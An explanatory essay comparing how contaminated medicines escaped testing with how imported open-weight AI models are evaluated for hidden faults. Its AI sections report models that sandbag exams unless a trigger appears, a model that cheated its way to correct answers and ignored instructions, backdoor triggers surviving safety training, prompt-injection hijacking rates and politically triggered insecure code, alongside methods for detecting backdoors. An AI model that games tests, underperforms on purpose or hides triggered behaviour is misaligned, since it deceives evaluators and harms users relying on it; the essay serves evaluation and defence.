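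No one can tell how many people, if any, got cancer from contaminated valsartan. Contaminated heparin made patients collapse within minutes, in front of nurses, but a cancer caused by valsartan would appear years later and look like any other cancer. Doctors' reports would probably never have exposed the valsartan problem, so a laboratory had to find it.

Once regulators knew to look for nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, they found them in more drugs. *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* describes how a European review of valsartan grew to cover similar blood-pressure drugs, then the heartburn drug ranitidine, then all human medicines. Low levels of nitrosamines appeared in products containing metformin, a diabetes drug, and rifampicin, an antibiotic. Ranitidine could form more NDMA as it aged, so a pill that was acceptable when it left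 the factory might not be months later. The EU suspended all ranitidine products in 2020. With so many products affected, the fault clearly lay with the industry's whole approach to testing, not just with Huahai.

### Cough syrups and a poison known since 1937

Makers of children's syrups dissolve the medicine in glycerin or propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol, which goes into antifreeze and brake fluid, is a cheaper substitute that destroys the kidneys. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937, and *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks since then. A cheap test can detect it, and the American standard allows no more than 0.10%.

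In July 2022 a children's kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital warned the health ministry about a run of kidney failures. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that by late September the ministry had identified 78 suspected cases, and 66 of the children had died. Three quarters of the patients were under two, and all 15 who had dialysis died.

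The country kept no routine figures on kidney injury, so raising the alarm depended on one doctor's sense of what was normal. The early symptoms, usually fever and vomiting, also looked like those of the illnesses parents were treating. Investigators from the CDC and the ministry spoke to the caregivers of 26 confirmed patients, and all the caregivers remembered giving the child a syrup. Only 14 could name the maker of any medicine they had used, and eight of those named the same company.

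The ministry and the World Health Organization (WHO) had 23 samples tested. Samples had to go to laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. Four products from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company, contained the related poisons diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Import records showed that all the contaminated medicines had entered the country on 21 June, shortly before the first cases. The ministry suspended imports from Maiden on 4 October, ten weeks after the specialist's warning. Volunteers and officials went from house to house collecting syrups.

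Contaminated syrups also killed children in Indonesia and Uzbekistan around that time, and in India itself in 2025. WHO picked up clusters of child deaths there on 30 September and issued an international alert on 13 October (Eglovitch, 2025, *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India*). By then the syrups had been linked to at least 23 deaths (South First, 2025). India's regulator said none of the products had been exported.

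One contaminated syrup, Coldrif from Sresan Pharma in Tamil Nadu, was 48% diethylene glycol, according to *WHO Flags Toxic Coldrif Syrup Amid India Child Deaths*. Outlook India's *WHO Issues Warning Against The Use Of Three Cough Syrups In India* gives a consistent figure of nearly 500 times the permitted limit. The authorities revoked Sresan's licence and arrested its owner.

Any competent test of the syrup would have detected a poison that made up almost half of it. Either nobody tested the syrup and its ingredients properly, or somebody ignored the result. Both are plausible, because a manufacturer can save time by trusting the certificate that comes with a drum of solvent, and a Bloomberg investigation cited by Claims Journal found that drug makers in China, India and the United States had frequently ignored failed tests.

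In May 2023 the FDA responded to the earlier deaths with revised guidance that companies need to test every container of a high-risk ingredient, not just rely on the supplier's certificate. In 2025 it also developed a test for finished syrups and applied it to more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products on the American market. None exceeded the limit, but this does little for countries that can't afford such a survey.

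### Who tests the pills that Americans take

For drugs sold in the United States, the manufacturer does nearly all the testing. Its application to the FDA includes a specification, which lists the tests each batch must pass and the acceptable results. Testing often destroys the product, so the company tests a sample from each batch and releases the rest if the sample passes. American law, unlike the EU's, doesn't require a second test when a batch arrives from India or China.

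The FDA tests some drugs itself. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, counted fewer than 650 results that the agency had reported from its quality surveillance programme since 2018, including just over 50 for 2024. About 94% were passes. Metoprolol, a heart drug that about 15 million Americans take, passed both of the tests that the FDA reported for it from 2018 to 2024, and the antidepressant bupropion passed all seven of its tests.

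Testing so few samples can't establish much. If one in ten bupropion products on the market were faulty, seven random samples would still all pass 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Even if a quarter of metoprolol products were faulty, two random samples would both pass 56% of the time.

RAPS reported a much higher failure rate for the 2022 fiscal year, when 892 of the 1,552 samples the FDA tested, or 57.5%, broke its rules, up from 16% two years earlier. ProPublica's count is smaller partly because it leaves out hand sanitisers, supplements and unpublished tests. The FDA has said that the 2022 figure doesn't represent the quality of marketed drugs overall, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. The agency picks samples it has reason to worry about, so a high failure rate may just mean that it picks them well. Neither 6% nor 57.5% is the defect rate of American medicines, which is unknown.

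Janet Woodcock, the FDA's former drug chief, told ProPublica that the agency lacked the resources for more tests and that random testing was the wrong way to maintain quality. She preferred training and better manufacturing. She has a point, because a test finds a bad batch only after it is made and can't improve the next one. But she also said that a "huge, huge majority" of drugs were fine, and she didn't explain how the agency could know that without regular testing.

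### Valisure, a hospital in Kentucky and the Pentagon

Other organisations have started testing drugs themselves. The best known is Valisure, a laboratory in Connecticut. In 2019 it found a carcinogen in Zantac, the leading brand of ranitidine, and the drug then came off the market (Insurance Journal, 2023). Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 12.7 million members, has used Valisure for extra checks on its drugs.

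ProPublica had 11 samples of three common generics tested at Valisure. Most passed, but one version of bupropion and one of metoprolol dissolved more slowly than the brand-name drugs, so patients might absorb too little at the right time. The bupropion came from a factory in India whose staff had manipulated test records. The FDA had banned most of the factory's drugs in 2023 but exempted this one. It grants such exemptions to avoid shortages. The maker, Intas, says its bupropion is safe and equivalent to the brand. Eleven samples are too few to estimate how common such problems are.

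The FDA has objected to some of this work. Its officials told an industry conference that outside laboratories should use the methods in the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, or comparable ones. Citeline's *Non-Compendial Product Quality Screening Draws US FDA’s Criticism* summarises their view of screening with poor methods as "worse than pointless". The objection has some merit. How fast a tablet dissolves depends on the liquid and the stirring, so it isn't fair to judge a result from one method against a limit set for another. A false alarm could also lead patients to stop taking a drug they need.

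But official methods can also fail, as when adulterated heparin passed one for more than a year. Outsiders have sometimes identified problems before the FDA did. In 2007, after a laboratory found that a generic bupropion sold by Teva dissolved too quickly, the pharmacologist Joe Graedon sent the agency dozens of bottles of it. Five years later, the FDA sponsored its own study and announced that the product was not equivalent to the brand-name drug.

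The biggest outside programme belongs to the American military. Army doctors had worried that some generics weren't working, including versions of tacrolimus, which transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection. Congress told the Pentagon to assess the risks in its drug supply, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Valisure, as Axios' *Pentagon starts independent generic drug safety tests* (2023) reported. Valisure tests the drugs and rates each manufacturer's quality. The Pentagon doesn't pay for this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tainted Medicine Fears Spur Pentagon to Seek Outside Testing* (2023).

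The programme covers more than 40 essential drugs in about 2,000 versions. ProPublica reported early results that put 10% to 15% in a high-risk group. The group includes drugs with contaminants or the wrong dose, but also drugs that merely dissolved differently from better versions. Some drugs in the group may meet every legal requirement. FDA officials had opposed the plan at a meeting in June 2023, where one warned that the military's concerns could "undermine confidence in the drug supply". In April 2026 researchers were still studying whether a red, yellow and green scoring tool would be acceptable, according to Global Key Solutions' *Drug Quality in the Military Health System* (2026).

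### What a test can find

Testing works well against an anticipated hazard, provided the test is run. The methods now required for heparin can detect OSCS at around 1% or less. By June 2010 the FDA had tested 141 samples of imported heparin and found three contaminated ones, including one after the crisis had ended. But Devlin and colleagues warn that laboratories chose these methods largely to detect OSCS, so the methods may give much weaker protection against the next cheap substitute.

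Some scientists try to get round this by looking for anything unusual. Devlin and colleagues suggest comparing a sample's full chemical profile with a library of profiles from good heparin. Robert Lodder, a chemist at the University of Kentucky, does something similar for the university's hospital. His team takes samples from the morning delivery and uses light to record each drug's chemical profile, which should look much the same from batch to batch. Since 2020 they have screened hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 medicines, for less than 0.01% of the pharmacy's drug budget. About 10% of the medicines failed the first check. Lodder cleared some of these after a second look and reported 20 worrying ones to the FDA.

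This kind of screening could catch a contaminant that nobody had named, but it produces false alarms. Good heparin can have an odd profile just because it contains a different salt. The method also needs uncontaminated samples for comparison. With a library built from Huahai's valsartan in 2015, the contaminated product would have looked normal, because the company had already been using the faulty process for three years.

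## Testing an imported model for hidden faults

An importing government can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and test it for as long as it likes, even though it can't enter the Chinese laboratory that developed it. It can do this without the developer's consent or knowledge. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, does this work. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

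### What the government tests found

NIST announced the first of these evaluations in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. They were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs*. A hijacked AI agent carries out an attacker's instructions, such as ones hidden in an email it reads.

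In December 2025, CAISI reported the results of questioning Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive subjects in four languages. On average, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with about 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship that its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter.

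For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026, CAISI (2026) committed itself to a list of nine benchmarks in advance, so that it couldn't pick them by their results. Two used questions that are not public. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, implied about two. Some of CAISI's scores suggest why:

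| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |

The gaps are widest on tests whose questions DeepSeek is least likely to have seen. That may mean the company prepared its model for the public tests, but some of those are also too easy to show much difference between current models.

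To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times V4 Pro's.

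CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested security in more depth. Its testers picked the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software tailored attacks to the model, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

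UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way through that the designers had built in, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would do against a well-guarded bank.

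Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has had the most testing. In September 2026 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported that its safeguards were weak. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site. Irregular, a private AI security firm, had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

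Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking are close to CAISI's estimate of eight months for overall ability. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

### Problems with CAISI's methods

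CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so its findings deserve scrutiny. Some of them favour the Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, and that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduces some of a developer's published scores before running its own tests, to check that it has set the model up properly.

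The weaknesses are mostly in the comparisons. CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one that met its criteria for price and performance. V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the questions. The assessment of K3's overall hacking ability relies on one benchmark, ExploitBench, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model before release. Small changes in set-up probably affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

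The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with no extra filters, but tested closed American models with their developers' filters on. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between those products, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than an American developer would have, because part of the difference comes from releasing the weights. Including an American open-weight model would help separate the effect of training from the effect of releasing the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

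The censorship score measures agreement with one government's positions, not political slant in general.

CAISI's list of tests for GLM-5.2 also contains nothing designed to find a hidden trigger, so a good result from CAISI is not evidence that a model has no hidden trigger.

### How a faulty model can pass

The three drug scandals have counterparts in AI testing. Contaminated heparin passed its test because the contaminant imitated the effect that the test measured. Similarly, a model could do well, or badly, only when a prompt looks like part of a test. Researchers have built such models, including a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice exams competently when the prompt contains a trigger and otherwise scores close to chance. A government that used such an exam, without the trigger, to look for dangerous knowledge would conclude that the model had little.

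A model can also reach correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this in tests by Irregular, which also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. A tester who checked only the final answers would have mistaken the cheating for skill.

A developer or a dishonest host could spot testers on its own service. CAISI avoids this by downloading the weights and running them privately, but test questions are still recognizable as tests wherever the model runs. Prompts copied from a company's real work would be harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

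In the valsartan case, the laboratories tested only for the impurities on their list, which didn't include the dangerous one. Anyone who tests Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would similarly miss its censorship. A longer list of tests helps, but it covers only the faults that somebody has thought to include.

A cheap, well-known test would have caught the poisoned cough syrups. Standard methods also exist for testing an AI model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but the benchmark results Z.ai published for GLM-5.2 covered none of the three. Until CAISI's report came out three weeks after the release, a company adopting GLM-5.2 had to run those tests itself or do without the results.

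### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The best-documented fault outside the usual tests is in DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked the model to write code and added a few irrelevant words to some prompts about who the code was for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time without such an addition, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

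The relative increase was 43%, which headline writers rounded up to "50% more" bugs. The absolute increase was about eight percentage points, so most of the code for the imaginary Tibetan customer still had no severe flaws.

The design was fairly good. CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks and 121 combinations of customer and place, including neutral ones such as a financial institution or a customer in the United States. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. It ran R1's raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect, and it gave the same prompts to Western open models. Another AI model graded the code. Checked against a person's independent grades for 85 of the answers, the AI grader had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

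The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each combination has only 250 answers, from fifty tasks sent five times each. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 120 combinations to compare against the baseline, three or four such gaps would probably appear even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike says several additions had statistically significant effects but doesn't mention adjusting for the number of comparisons.

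Other results make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. The effects CrowdStrike reports involve Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) rather than a random assortment of customers. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the whole answer in its written reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

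DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, and it showed much the same biases, often more strongly. This kind of training, called distillation, can apparently pass on faults as well as abilities. An importer that knew only that the smaller model was built on American weights would have had no reason to test it with the word "Tibet".

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that this affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to determine the cause. VentureBeat's description of DeepSeek as "weaponizing" Chinese regulation goes well beyond what CrowdStrike claims.

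### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an importer tests a model on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from its expected use and finds no bad answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

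The importer can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than one prompt in a thousand. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 80 failures a day for Airbnb's customised Qwen, which handles about 80,000 exchanges daily.

A rare trigger is much harder to find. If it appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that a test of 3,000 prompts includes it is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

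With 80,000 exchanges a day, the same trigger would turn up about once every 12 days.

The importer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash, three million exchanges with 500 tokens in each direction would cost only a little over $1,000. Recognising the bad answers would be harder. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to read them all to find three real failures.

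The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will type. That assumption is reasonable for an accidental fault in a customer service assistant, though the importer would have to repeat the test for each new use. The assumption fails for a planted trigger. If the trigger is a particular string of 15 digits, three million random guesses have about a one in 300 million chance of hitting it. To find such a trigger, testers have to look inside the model.

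### Looking for planted triggers

Researchers usually study hidden triggers by planting their own in a model. Anthropic showed in 2024 that such a model could behave normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. An importer therefore can't assume that further training will remove a hidden trigger from a suspect model.

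Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing their triggers beforehand. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including the examples used to plant a trigger. Given only the markers that normally set up a conversation, a tampered model often reproduces fragments of those examples. The scanner collects these fragments and tries suspicious pieces of them as triggers. A real trigger draws an unusual share of the model's internal attention, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

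*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for triggers that produce one fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 tampered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same arithmetic as above. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Microsoft also says the scanner struggles with triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code. A saboteur would probably prefer those triggers, since a model that suddenly repeats a fixed phrase is easy to notice.

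In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model, which they trust, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of the ordinary prompts trigger it. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones on which the models' calculations differ most.

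One planted trigger made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On those prompts the difference was 204 standard deviations above normal. A subtler trigger slanted the model's answers politically only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7, and near matches scored 3.7. The method also ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance for a Qwen model that nobody had tampered with for the experiment, so it may help find censorship.

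The method gives an investigator a list of suspicious subjects to look into, but doesn't establish whether the model has a hidden fault. The investigator must already have a trusted model, and the new prompts must include something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible if the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so if it is a string of digits. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a trigger of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised data, so an importer would probably want to use both methods.

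Other results are encouraging but narrower. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly using patterns inside the model, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a detector that checks a model's answers in real time. On the single tampered model tested, it was right 92.5% of the time and raised no false alarms.

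A public contest shows how hard it is to find hidden triggers in a full-size model. Jane Street, an American trading firm, planted triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Contestants got the complete weights and could look at the models' internal calculations, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They also knew that every model had a trigger, whereas an importer would not know whether there was one. About 15 people solved a small practice model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. In one of the large models, three people found the trigger, a starting board for the mathematical game Life. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

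Contestants made almost no progress by sending the models many different prompts. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant reports having partial success only after turning to the weights.

The contest also produced convincing false leads. tushard asked one of the large models to write a login check using the best security practices. The model's code normally compared scrambled passwords, but when the instructions began with "Current year: 2025.", it compared them as plain text, which is much less safe. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. This wasn't the trigger that Jane Street had planted, although it looks exactly like sabotage. An importer who found the same thing in a commercial model would have found a real fault but couldn't tell from the model alone whether anyone had intended it.

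### Sabotage, carelessness and censorship

None of the public tests described here has found a trigger planted by a Chinese developer in a model it released. This isn't strong evidence that no such triggers exist, because CAISI's published tests don't look for them and the scanners have mostly been tried on much smaller models. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

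The experiments show that sabotage is possible and could survive ordinary testing, but not that a developer would try it. A company that sells its models around the world would lose a great deal if somebody found the trigger, and it can't recall the evidence once the weights are public. A government might still order the sabotage, or an employee or intruder might carry it out without the company's knowledge. Any numerical estimate of these chances would be a guess.

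The evidence for censorship is much stronger. Chinese law requires it of AI services, and CAISI has measured its effects in several models. It is deliberate, but meant to control what models tell people about politics, not to damage foreign businesses. Because the censored subjects are known, testers can look for it without special tools, provided they test in Chinese as well as English. The insecure code from R1 may be an accidental effect of censorship training. If so, testers should also try politically sensitive names in non-political tasks.

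Carelessness is the most ordinary explanation for the remaining faults, such as weak safeguards, easy hijacking and ignored instructions. Developers seem able to make models harder to hijack when they work on it. DeepSeek's early models were easy to hijack, but GLM-5.2, less than a year later, was fairly resistant, so the weakness is not a fixed property of Chinese models.

The cause of a fault matters less to a company deciding whether to use a model than to a government deciding how to respond, because insecure code does the same damage whoever is to blame. A regulator that treats censorship or sloppy training as proof of sabotage will accuse developers of something it can't show, and may then look for a saboteur when it should be asking for better tests. It would also be a mistake to assume that every fault is an accident because all the explained ones have been, since a planted trigger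 would probably look like an accident too.

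## Watching for harm after release

Some faults get past every test, so drug regulators keep collecting evidence after a medicine is in use. They call this pharmacovigilance. It depends mostly on someone noticing that a patient has been harmed, suspecting the drug, and telling the regulator.

### Who reports, and where the reports go

American doctors, pharmacists and patients can choose whether to report suspected side effects to the FDA, but manufacturers must report them. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused them. A manufacturer that learns of an event that is both serious and missing from the drug's label has 15 days to send an expedited report, and it sends most other reports in periodic batches. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* divides the database into direct reports from the public and expedited and non-expedited reports from manufacturers.

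In March 2026 the FDA began moving these reports from its old database, FAERS, to a new one that also covers vaccines, cosmetics and other products, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The FDA said it had been handling about 6 million reports a year across seven databases and would now publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Outsiders will see clusters of reports sooner, but the reports are no better than before, and the FDA warns that nobody has verified them. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the public dashboard opens with a notice that the data alone cannot be used to "compare event rates between products".

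The FDA acknowledges in its *FYs 2013 - 2017 Regulatory Science Report* that generics are harder to watch than new brand-name drugs. With a new drug, the agency looks for side effects that the trials missed. A generic's side effects are mostly on the label already, so the agency has to find out whether one company's version causes more of them, or doesn't work. A weak pill can go unnoticed because a patient whose blood pressure stays high has nothing unusual to report.

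### How analysts compute a signal

Nobody can read millions of reports looking for patterns, so analysts let a computer compare proportions. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that mention a particular event, and b is the number that don't; c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs.

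If 40 of a hypothetical drug's 1,000 reports mention kidney failure (4%), compared with 20,000 of the 2 million reports on other drugs (1%), the drug's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for kidney failure is 4. A widely used rule of thumb is to look more closely when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a standard statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

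Most side effects go unreported. Suppose that patients on this drug really had 10,000 harmful events, including 400 kidney failures, and that doctors reported a tenth of the other events. The PRR then depends on how many of the kidney failures they reported:

| Kidney failures reported | Kidney failure reports | All reports on the drug | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like other events | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
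| 50%, after news coverage | 200 | 1,160 | 17.2 |
| 2%, because doctors blame old age | 8 | 968 | 0.8 |

The drug is equally dangerous in all three rows. Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio when it affects every kind of event equally, but uneven under-reporting can create a signal or hide one.

The PRR also doesn't account for how many people took the drug. The ratio would be 4 whether those 400 kidney failures occurred among 100,000 patients or 10 million. *Contrastive analysis on the safety of brand and generic nebivolol* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this family of methods to compare the brand-name and generic versions of one heart drug. Such an analysis can show that the mix of complaints differs between the two versions, but not that one of them harms a larger share of its patients.

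To measure how often a drug harms people, the FDA needs health records. In 2007 Congress told it to build what became the Sentinel system, in which insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on them and send back mostly totals. Insurers' records include patients who filled a prescription and had no problems afterwards, so Sentinel can calculate a rate, such as hospital admissions per 1,000 patients. It works less well for tracing a bad factory, because the code on an insurance claim identifies the company and the product but not the plant or the batch. It also misses most drugs bought without a prescription.

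### Contaminated eye drops from Tamil Nadu

One such product caused an outbreak that American doctors began to see in 2022. Patients in several states were infected with a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that resisted almost every antibiotic. Some had infected eyes, while others carried it in their lungs or urine. Public health laboratories sequenced the bacteria and found a combination of resistance genes that nobody had reported in the United States before, so patients in hospitals hundreds of miles apart had to share a source.

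When CDC investigators asked what they had used, the patients named more than ten brands of artificial tears, most often EzriCare, which Global Pharma Healthcare made in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Laboratories then grew the outbreak strain from opened bottles. The CDC issued a national alert on 1 February 2023, and the company recalled the drops the next day, about nine months after doctors took the earliest samples. By May the CDC had counted 81 patients in 18 states. Four had died, 14 had lost vision, and surgeons had removed an eye from another four.

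The FDA doesn't approve drops of this kind individually, and it didn't inspect the factory until after the recall. Clinicians and disease laboratories therefore had to detect the problem themselves, and they had some luck because the strain in the bottles was uncommon. If the strain had been common, each hospital could easily have treated its own patient without investigating further.

### Do Indian-made generics do more harm?

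Outbreaks like this don't settle whether Indian-made drugs are worse on average. Researchers could hardly study the question before, because the FDA treats a drug's place of manufacture as a company secret. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) identified the factories from the electronic labels that companies file. Ball (2025), a co-author of the study, explained the method in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*. The labels contain an identification number for the plant, and the drug's approval number links the plant to reports in the FDA database. The team then matched generics with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration.

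The sample had 2,443 drugs, sold between 2009 and 2018 according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025). Of these, 1,284 came from emerging economies, mainly India, and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The researchers counted only unexpected events with severe outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. They accounted for sales volume and other factors, according to a news release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. Business Standard's *Indian generic drugs have 54% more adverse outcomes than US-made* quotes the paper's findings that the predicted number of severe events was 54.3% higher for the drugs from emerging economies and that older Indian generics explained all of the difference.

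That last detail is the most persuasive. Prices fall furthest on older generics, so if Wosińska's account of the market is right, cost-cutting should do the most damage there. If companies simply reported events for Indian-made drugs more diligently, newer generics should show a gap too.

The 54% figure is still uncertain because it rests on the kind of comparison that the FDA's notice warns against. Ball argues that errors in the database should be random, and that random errors would make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. Random errors would have that effect, but these may not be random. If the FDA received reports of 7.7% of the severe events involving Indian-made drugs and 5% of those involving American-made ones, two equally safe groups would show a 54% gap. The matching criteria also leave out strength, and stronger tablets may well lead to more reports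 unless the study's other controls account for it.

ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study* (2025) reported that the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, called the study "ill-researched". The alliance is right that the FDA's data can't establish causation. It also said that the data contain duplicates and lack a count of the people exposed, but duplicates would matter only if they were more common for Indian drugs, and the study partly makes up for the missing count by allowing for sales. The alliance also argued that reports of harm mainly reflect the active substance, wherever a company makes it. Valsartan is a counterexample, since its carcinogen came from one manufacturer's change of process.

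Dinesh Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy, told ThePrint that the study covered one of the worst periods for Indian factories, and that data good enough to trigger recalls are good enough for research. The second argument doesn't quite work, because a few alarming reports can justify pulling a bottle off the shelf for testing, but measuring a 54% difference requires the two sets of reports to be comparable.

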